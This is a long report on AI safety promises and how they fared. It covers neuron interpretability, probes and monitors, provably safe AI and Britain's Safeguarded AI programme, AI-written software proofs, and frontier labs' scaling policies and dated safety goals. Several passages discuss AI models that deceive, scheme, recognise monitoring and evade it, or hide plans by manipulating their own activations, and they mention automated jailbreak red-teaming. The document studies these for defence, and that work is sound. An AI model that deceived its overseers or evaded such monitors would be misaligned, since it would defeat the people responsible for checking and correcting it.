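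*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested some of these claims on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, its error at predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent, so its predictions depend mostly on relatively few strong activations. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted a simulation based on its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

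Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons usually represented related ideas.

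Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested practical uses. Neurons the researchers chose as detectors found harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap found that most methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A reviewer could use such a finding to reject a safety case based on the claim that the knowledge is gone.

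These studies weaken the claim that superposition makes networks unreadable, and they could make the ambitious programme worth another attempt. But reading neurons is still far from enough to give an assurance about a model. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million if the two signs count separately, and 2 per cent of the larger figure is still about 65,000 unexplained. A model's tendency to deceive may also depend on how thousands of well-understood neurons interact, just as someone can know every word in a contract and still miss a trap in it.

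### Interpretability as one layer among several

Nanda thinks researchers have been too attached to the hope of understanding a model so completely that they could be sure it contains no deception. Nanda proposes instead treating interpretability as one of several contributions to safety, and says it is "not a silver bullet".

A tool that often fails can still be useful in this role if it catches cases that the other safeguards miss. Suppose one monitor reads a model's outputs and misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, and a probe on the model's activations misses 30 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, the pair misses only 3 per cent. If the probe fails on everything that the first monitor misses, the pair still misses 10 per cent. A safety case that combines several layers therefore needs evidence about how often they fail together. That evidence is hard to collect for a model that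 can recognise monitoring and try to evade it.

Probes can also cut the cost of monitoring. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe flags 70 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the rest. A slower, more accurate checker then has to review only about 10,000 conversations, but the 30 harmful ones that the probe misses go unchecked.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* that Google uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. They found that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, so they had to develop new designs. Combining a probe with a language model that reads the conversation gave the best accuracy for the cost.

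Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A safety case can cite them as an extra check but cannot yet rely on them alone.

### How the promises scored

#### Amodei's two dates

In April 2025, Amodei stated a company goal and a personal forecast that are easy to confuse. The goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The forecast was about an "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems. Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within 5 to 10 years (April 2030 to April 2035).

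The goal's deadline, "by 2027", can mean before 2027 begins or before it ends. On the first reading, Anthropic has less than four weeks left and will almost certainly miss it, given what Lindsey wrote about the monitors. On the second, it has a little over a year. The team's change of direction does not rule out success, because detecting problems does not require a complete understanding of the network. The change may even help, since the new priorities are closer to detection than the old ones were. Anthropic also had a more specific roadmap goal for using interpretability in its alignment assessments, but retired it in October 2026.

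"Most model problems" needs a definition before anyone can score the forecast. Nobody can count a model's undiscovered problems directly, so one workable test would be to plant many different faults in models and count how many auditors find. The auditors would need to find at least 15 out of 20 to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their tools detect more than half of such faults. Even then, planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, and the test would need a comparison group without interpretability tools to establish whether the tools made the difference.

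Amodei expected MRI-like scans of AI models to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. But he also thought that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the earliest date forecast for the scans. On those dates, a developer who planned to rely on the scans would build such systems before the scans were available. Amodei described this as a race and argued for speeding up interpretability research and using export controls to gain time.

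#### Casper's predictions

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, a researcher who had long criticised the field for neglecting practical tests, made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. He gave probabilities of 80 to 99 per cent to three results, such as a demonstration that features looked sensible to people. He gave the other seven between 5 and 25 per cent, and most of those were practical achievements, such as removing a harmful behaviour as effectively as standard training methods.

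Anthropic published the paper, which described millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, on 21 May. By Casper's own grading, the three likely results appeared and the seven unlikely ones did not. His probabilities added up to 3.74 expected successes, 0.74 more than the paper achieved. The predictions were still very accurate. Their average squared error was about 0.02, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

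Casper judged his own predictions, and they covered only about two weeks, so they are little evidence of whether anyone can forecast a method years ahead. They still show that a sceptic can make claims precise enough to be proved wrong. The practical comparisons he expected Anthropic to leave out were also similar to those on which Google DeepMind got its negative results a year later.

#### The AI Impacts question

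*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted by the research group AI Impacts in autumn 2023. One question was whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, defined as a correct explanation of its internal decision-making that people could understand. Only 20 per cent of respondents gave this better than even odds.

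The question sets a higher standard than Amodei's goal in one respect, because ordinary users, not just specialists with access to a model's weights, would need to get the explanation. A chatbot's fluent account of its own reasons would not settle the question unless somebody could show that the account was correct.

| Statement | Type and date due | Small example | Systems in real use | Good enough to carry a safety claim |
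|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's XAI, 2016 | Goal, 2021 | On time | Delivered in narrower form: explanations that help some users with some tasks | Late |
| Amodei's goal of detecting most problems, 2025 | Goal, start or end of 2027 | On time for some planted faults | Not yet due; tools already help with audits and monitoring | Not yet due |
| Amodei's "MRI for AI", 2025 | Forecast, 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
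| Casper's ten predictions, 2024 | Forecasts, Anthropic's next paper | All ten on the right side of 50 per cent | Outside the forecasts | Outside the forecasts |
| AI Impacts question, 2023 | Forecast, 2028 | Outside the question | Not yet due | Outside the question |

XAI is the only entry here that can count towards the base rate so far. Its rating of "late" depends on the assumption that people need explanations that are true as well as helpful to trust a system to the right degree. A scorer who counted only the effect on users could rate the result a narrower delivery at that level too, but not a full one, because the programme's own retrospective found that explanations sometimes made people perform worse.

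## Programmes that promised provably safe AI

Interpretability researchers want to understand a network well enough to trust it. Another group of researchers would leave the network opaque and demand a mathematical proof about its effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called this approach guaranteed safe AI and gave it three parts:

1. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
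2. The safety specification states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
3. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

A proof about a network alone does not include a world model, so the aircraft proofs by Katz and colleagues covered only the network's advice. Proving that two aircraft will not collide would also require equations for how both aircraft move.

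Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much trust they deserve. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom, models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. Their scale for specifications runs from the intuitions of human judges, through handwritten rules for a few limited properties, to a complete description of everything people might want.

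### An example: a battery on a power grid

Dalrymple (2024) suggested in *Safeguarded AI* that balancing electricity grids could be an early use of such proofs. A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Suppose a neural network controls a large battery on a small island and decides once a minute how much power the battery should supply or absorb. The numbers in this example are invented and the physics is much simplified.

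Let x be the difference between the grid's frequency and its normal 50 hertz. The world model is:

next x = x + u + w

Here u is the battery's effect, which the network sets based on x. The model limits w, the effect of unexpected changes in supply and demand, to 0.1 hertz in either direction. The safety specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

The verifier has to prove that for every x between −0.5 and 0.5, the network chooses a u that brings x + u to between −0.4 and 0.4. Any permitted w then leaves x between −0.5 and 0.5. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so the proof covers any length of time. Current verifiers could probably prove this, because the network has only one input.

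The guarantee rests on unproved assumptions that the frequency starts in the permitted range, the sensor measures it correctly, the battery never runs flat, and the limit on w is right. If a power station fails while x + u is −0.4, and the failure lowers the frequency by another 0.4 hertz, the frequency drops to 0.8 hertz below normal. The proof is still correct, but only for a grid where such failures don't happen.

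Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how uncertainty about the world model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved within it holds in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per minute, the guaranteed probability over a year (525,600 minutes) is only 59 per cent. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in the model would be harmless. A guarantee of 99.95 per cent requires an ε of about one in a billion, and a proof about the network can't show that the model is that accurate.

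Dalrymple also gives a more ambitious example of a specification. It requires a chance below 1 in 10,000 that the AI controller causes harm to anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Somebody still has to define "harm" in the mathematical language of the model.

### The argument that only proof will do

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already made the stronger claim that proof is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI with broad, human-level abilities or better.

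Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. They hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions to forbid. People can then require an AI to prove that each action it recommends is safe, even if nobody understands the AI itself. A more intelligent AI can't get around a valid proof. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* sets the standard that harm must be impossible under the laws of physics.

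If "guarantees" means "proves", the claim that proof is the only path is true almost by definition. The controversial step concerns modelling physical and social systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote, with fifteen others, concedes that its approach may not be the only route to such guarantees.

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that their path would "soon be technically feasible", but gave no date. In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in *Provably Safe AI* that many researchers in the area expected AI would, in about two years, prove theorems at the level of people with PhDs. That forecast was good. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete computer-checked proof that Claude had written in 11 days.

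Goldhaber and Omohundro described a hopeful scenario in which groups would adapt an open AI model in 2025 to rewrite the world's software with proofs, and security flaws would rapidly disappear. They offered this as a possibility, so it isn't a failed forecast, but a safety plan that treated it as a forecast would have been badly wrong.

### A bet about a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro listed fourteen projects that could advance provable safety. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an invitation to co-write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thought the lock was an excellent test of the whole approach and offered to bet against it. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000, on these terms:

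- Hatfield-Dodds wins if, at the end of 2026, nobody has a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three copies.
- Goldhaber wins if, by the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed. If one of them succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock can study it in advance.
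- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether production happened, each side gives half its stake to charity.

At these odds Goldhaber needs a 9 per cent chance of winning to break even. In a later comment under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Goldhaber put the chance below 10 per cent because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede because AI might still speed up the work. The first deadline is less than four weeks away.

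Omohundro declined to bet, explaining that the list described what should happen and was not a prediction. The fourteen projects are therefore goals, and only the lock has a date.

### Objections and replies

Critics argued in 2024 that nobody can model the physical world well enough for such proofs to stop the most serious threats from AI. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on details of human cells that scientists have to measure. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand.

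They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what the person will do, and the verifier can check every case. The grid example treats w this way. But the list has to be complete, and a long list can make the proof impossible. For example, if the islanders might all switch on their heaters in the same minute, the battery may be too small for any controller to keep the frequency in range.

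Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would need to make reliable plans, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't show that a world model good enough for a safety proof is possible, because the AI would need to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the proof has to cover every plan that might work. The AI's knowledge could also be in a form that no human can check.

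Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps a reviewer, who can ask an engineer whether 0.1 hertz is a sensible limit, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists world models with formal guarantees as a research topic and describes sound abstractions of physical laws as "challenging to construct".

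The other main objection is that nobody can specify harm. Hatfield-Dodds proposed trying to write a specification that would block dangerous outcomes in a biology lab without also blocking valuable research. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that specifications become harder to write as a system's uses become more open-ended. They suggest narrower rules for particular applications, such as a limit on how harmful a molecule from an automated drug laboratory could be. For vaguer concepts, a specification could use a neural network that has learned them, but it would then include the network's mistakes.

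A commenter who had worked on provable security in cryptography warned that, after decades of refining their methods, cryptographers still find errors in published proofs or discover that their definition of "secure" was wrong. Omohundro answered critics by predicting that AI would soon produce verified systems quickly and cheaply. That would help with errors in proofs, because a computer can check them, but it would not correct a bad definition.

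### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, made the largest attempt to carry out the proposal. It gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million, with Dalrymple as director.

Dalrymple set out the original plan in February 2024. AI models would help experts build a world model and a safety specification, and people would review every change. Other AI models would train a controller and search for a proof that it was safe enough. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and the controller could be deployed only if the proof passed. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker would reject an invalid one.

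ARIA wanted its programme to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one field where full use could be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple also hoped for an international consensus that countries and companies could make powerful AI safe in this way in less than 15 years.

| Part | Original plan | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language for world models and specifications, with software to store them and check proofs | Kept and expanded |
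| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit to develop the AI side of the gatekeeper, from early 2026 to the end of 2027 | Cancelled; ARIA moved the money to tools |
| Applications | Small first projects, then two to four teams with significant funding in fields such as power grids | Second phase cancelled; first projects continue; new work starts with cybersecurity |
| Wider aim | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Replaced by making society more resilient |

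The dates for the machine learning work come from ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, and the number of application teams comes from a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site.

ARIA cancelled the machine learning work shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that AI had advanced faster than expected and that general models would probably soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop. He added that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

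Fast progress also undermined the applications. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had hoped to show a safer way to release AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's new thesis, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". In a call open until July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical software, or to attack it. One proposed demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. DARPA's earlier HACMS programme had set a precedent by putting verified software on a helicopter, where it withstood sustained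 attacks by testers.

ARIA cancelled the main experiment before it began, so we can't conclude that a gatekeeper won't work. But by ARIA's account, a safety plan from 2024 would have failed if it relied on gatekeepers being ready before high-risk AI became widely available. The programme still ends in December 2027, and its tools could be useful well beyond cybersecurity.

### AI-written proofs about software

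Proofs about ordinary software now take much less human labour. They used to require experts and a great deal of patience. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

Language models suit this work because a proof checker catches their mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification mainstream, partly because people would want proofs about code that AI had written. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. AI produced verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

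Galois, a formal methods company, found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person as project manager. In *lf-lean*, a later project by the company Theorem, AI models translated 97 per cent of the 1,276 statements in a logic textbook and proved the translations correct without help. Theorem estimates that the whole task would have taken people almost three years of work. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production use.

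The biggest result came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically turned these tests into specifications, which required Claude to prove that the program would exit normally on every input up to 64 megabytes (more than 10^150,000,000 inputs), without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

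Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical program had about 18,000 machine instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

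These proofs also have a world model, which assumes a RISC-V processor and a simplified version of Linux. They show only that the programs don't fail in the listed ways, and a program that passes can still give the wrong answer. For one compression program, zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows its published standard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model and specification.

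### Why correct code is not the same as safe behaviour

A neural network runs on ordinary code, and Claude might be able to prove that this code never crashes and always does the network's arithmetic correctly. The same proof would hold for a network trained to deceive its users, because that network differs from an honest one only in its weights.

Proving that the network behaves safely would require a property that covers what its weights make it do. For a software library, the property can be that the program exits normally, and the processor's manual defines what every instruction does. For a chatbot, the property would have to cover the effects of advice on people, which again raises the problems of specifying harm and modelling the world. A verifier can also check a program one component at a time, but a network doesn't divide neatly into components.

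Tegmark therefore suggests using powerful networks to write verified programs, then deploying the programs instead of the networks. This works only for tasks that a conventional program can do. The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares this limit to a physicist who can write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their mother. An AI could write a verified program that brakes the warehouse cart after a stop signal, but the cart would still need a network to recognise people.

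Verified software can still support a safety case for an AI system. A developer who keeps a model in a sandbox could cite a proof that no file the model writes can crash the program that reads it. The proof would not cover a misconfigured network connection or an employee whom the model persuades to let it out.

### How the promises scored

| Statement | Type and date due | Small example | Systems in real use | Good enough to carry a safety claim |
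|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro on provably safe AGI, 2023 | Forecast, "soon" | Delivered for software | Delivered in narrower form: software only | Not delivered for advanced AI |
| AI theorem proving at PhD level, 2024 | Forecast, about mid-2026 | On time | Outside the forecast | Outside the forecast |
| Unpickable lock, 2024 | Bet, end of 2026 for the lock, end of 2027 for the attempts to pick it | Not yet due, and probably heading for "late" | Outside the bet | Outside the bet |
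| Safeguarded AI's tools, 2024 | Goal, end of 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Safeguarded AI's gatekeeper, 2024 | Goal, end of 2027 | Abandoned: ARIA cancelled the team that was to build it | Goal changed: cybersecurity first | Goal changed |
| Kleppmann on mainstream verification, 2025 | Forecast, no date | Delivered | Delivered in narrower form: large projects, not yet routine | Outside the forecast |

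The gatekeeper can already be counted in the base rate as a promise not kept on time, because ARIA has dropped the work meant to deliver it. Someone applying a stricter standard could wait until the end of 2027, since a few of the first application projects are still running.

The forecast about theorem proving was right, but it was about a tool for writing proofs rather than a method for showing that an AI system is safe. Anyone who excludes it from the base rate for that reason should disclose the exclusion, because it is the clearest success in the table.

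## What AI companies said they would have ready

ARIA could drop its gatekeeper without endangering anyone because it had no AI model to deploy behind it. Frontier AI companies are in a harder position. Several have published policies that specify which safeguards a model would need if it had certain dangerous capabilities. For the most capable models, some of those safeguards depended on research that nobody had done.

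### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023 (Anthropic 2023). It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of capabilities with the safeguards they required. ASL-1 was for systems such as chess programs, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots available at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone.

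Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Its early guess was that ASL-4 safeguards would include an "affirmative case", meaning evidence and argument that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe by itself. Making that case would require progress in interpretability, alignment training and testing. Anthropic acknowledged that it was generally impossible in 2023 to provide affirmative evidence that a model was safe.

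The policy therefore relied on future research, but it also set a rule in case the research came late. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. This was conditional release, as in the warehouse cart example, but it was unusually strict because it covered training as well as sale. Anthropic allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly.

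In May 2025, Anthropic put into use the ASL-3 safeguards it had specified in advance. They included classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous information. They also included limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to steal a model's weights.

In March 2025 Anthropic defined new capability thresholds, including the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, but it did not define all the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force from 14 May, left the ASL-4 standards for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme to "a future update". Anthropic also no longer had to describe the safeguards one level ahead, only before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold. A footnote added that it might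 lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

#### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole structure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not cause or enable a catastrophe, and can choose how to make it. This replaces the list of controls for each future level.

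Anthropic still commits to delay a highly capable model, meaning one roughly able to double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments, Anthropic will wait until its precautions match theirs. The policy does not require a delay in the more likely case, where some competitors are close behind and careless.

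Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to inconclusive testing. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

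Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that nothing in the new policy stops a release beforehand. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, had anticipated such complaints, replying that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The 2025 footnote supports this. But until 2026 Anthropic had to stop unless it found a reason to continue, and now it may continue unless one of two special situations applies. A safety argument from 2023 that relied on the pause would have lost that support before any model reached the higher levels.

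Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in November it paused general releases of new advanced models. A reviewer can give the company credit for that decision without assuming it will make the same one next time.

### A sketch of the missing argument

Anthropic had already explored what an ASL-4 safety case might contain. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) outlined three hypothetical arguments that a model capable of sabotage would not cause a disaster. These arguments were not company policy.

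The first sketch relies on interpretability, and Grosse builds it from roughly these steps:

1. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, or something similar, to find features that correspond to deception, harmful intent and planning to do harm.
2. The developer monitors these features whenever the model runs. If the most worrying ones activate more than a handful of times, it withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
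3. Researchers strengthen or weaken features to check whether the model behaves differently when it believes that nobody is testing it.
4. One team trains a misaligned model to evade these checks, and another team tries to catch it.

The first step is the hardest. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that an autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training examples. A feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" should almost never activate in ordinary use; if it activated more often, the developer would have to withdraw the model. The autoencoder may therefore fail to learn the feature that matters most. Researchers could look for it in transcripts of harmful behaviour, or in the model before its safety training, but they would then have to show that the feature they found also works in real use.

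In a reply to Goldowsky-Dill, someone apparently involved in the sketch agreed that this was an open problem and suggested that the alarm might have to combine several features. For example, it could go off when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for a fictional character are not. Without the second condition, a model writing a murder mystery might trigger the alarm.

The sketch also assumes that a model could not work out how to manipulate its own activations unless training gave it a signal to learn from. Grosse notes that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and that nobody has a clear idea how to do so. A commenter on *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* proposed asking Claude for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and seeing whether larger models do better. If they did,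 the same skill might help a model hide a plan.

The second sketch assumes the model may be hostile and limits what it can do. A weaker, trusted model monitors its outputs, and researchers stage opportunities for sabotage to see whether the model takes them. Grosse lists as an open problem how to make these tests indistinguishable from real use. In the third sketch, researchers give the model a private place to reason during training and measure whether deceptive reasoning earns higher rewards than honest reasoning. If deceptive reasoning doesn't earn higher rewards, training has given the model little reason to become deceptive. But the model may reason in ways that never appear in the private text.

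Grosse concluded that none of the sketches fully succeeds. The case for the interpretability sketch has since weakened, because Google DeepMind found that autoencoder features were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent. Anthropic's newer tools, which translate activations into text, could replace the autoencoders in the first two steps, but they would have to be more reliable than they are now.

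### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, but neither framework solved the problem of needing evidence that does not exist yet.

Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level. The case must account for how much the safeguards reduce the risk, how likely and serious misuse would be, and how widely the company will release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds this more detailed than what other companies offer, but notes that Google DeepMind sets no numerical confidence level or safety margin. Google DeepMind also appears to write the case after measuring the model's capabilities, whereas the review recommends writing it before development begins. A company can then discover early that it lacks a method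 it will need, rather than when the model is finished and the pressure to release it is greatest.

Google DeepMind has at least opened one of its safety cases to outside review. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites a review by Barrett and colleagues of the company's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims of its own. Because the argument rests on the model's inability, it does not depend on a future verification method.

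OpenAI's framework leaves more to the company's judgement. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examined what the document demands, requests, encourages and allows, and found that OpenAI requests evaluations of a small minority of AI risks and demands none. The chief executive can also approve the release of models with more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers have released such models. The paper analysed only the document, and OpenAI may be stricter in practice.

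Google DeepMind and Anthropic both allow themselves to judge their safeguards against those of competitors. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a release counts as adding less risk if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection. This can be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, each can use another's missing safeguard as a reason to release without it. Anthropic now uses the same kind of reasoning, and requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on safety, for any risk report in which that reasoning plays a major role.

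### Anthropic's dated goals

The 2026 policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but promises to grade its progress openly. The table covers the goals it had closed by the end of October 2026, with dates and outcomes from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). "Constitution" refers to Anthropic's document describing how it wants Claude to behave.

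| Goal | Target | Stated confidence | Outcome, according to Anthropic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished 29 March | On time |
| Choose and start security research projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April | On time, or a day late |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None given | Met by 8 July | On time, or up to a week late |
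| Isolated research environment, first phase | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | None given | "Broadly achieved" | Late against the first date |
| Prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Met by 30 September | On time |
| Check training data against the constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate | Done, but no longer routine because it found nothing new | On time, then abandoned |
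| Alignment assessments using interpretability | 1 October 2026 | Moderate for interpretability, high for the rest | Partly met; retired 19 October | Delivered in narrower form |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met 6 October 2026 | On time |

#### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them combined. It tested an automated system with eight questions on each of three generations of its classifiers against biological weapons, for a total of 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in one. It took one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months.

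This is a clear success, with two limits. The goal mentioned both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Finding jailbreaks more effectively also does not show that none remain, so a safety case could cite the tool as a thorough test but not as a guarantee.

#### The isolated research environment

Anthropic wanted to know what its work would be like under extreme security, with strict physical controls and networks cut off from the internet. The first phase of the project required only an inventory of the components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before it was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months so that the staff could do more urgent security work. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might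 arrive.

By October it had produced the inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much they slowed people down, but it had paid little attention to physical security. In some ways this work went beyond what the first phase required, so "broadly achieved" is a fair description. The work was still late by the original date, and the inventory would not have been available to a plan that needed it in May.

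#### Inference verification

A safety case usually describes tests on one set of weights. If an attacker or another AI system later alters those weights, the tests no longer apply to the model in use. Anthropic therefore set out to build a prototype that could sign a model's outputs, tying each one to a known set of weights.

The prototype now runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's models. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all model outputs in its internal traffic, which has already caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic originally called the project "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because several techniques can provide high assurance and the old name suggested just one. A scorer who took "provable" to mean a mathematical proof could therefore choose "delivered in narrower form".

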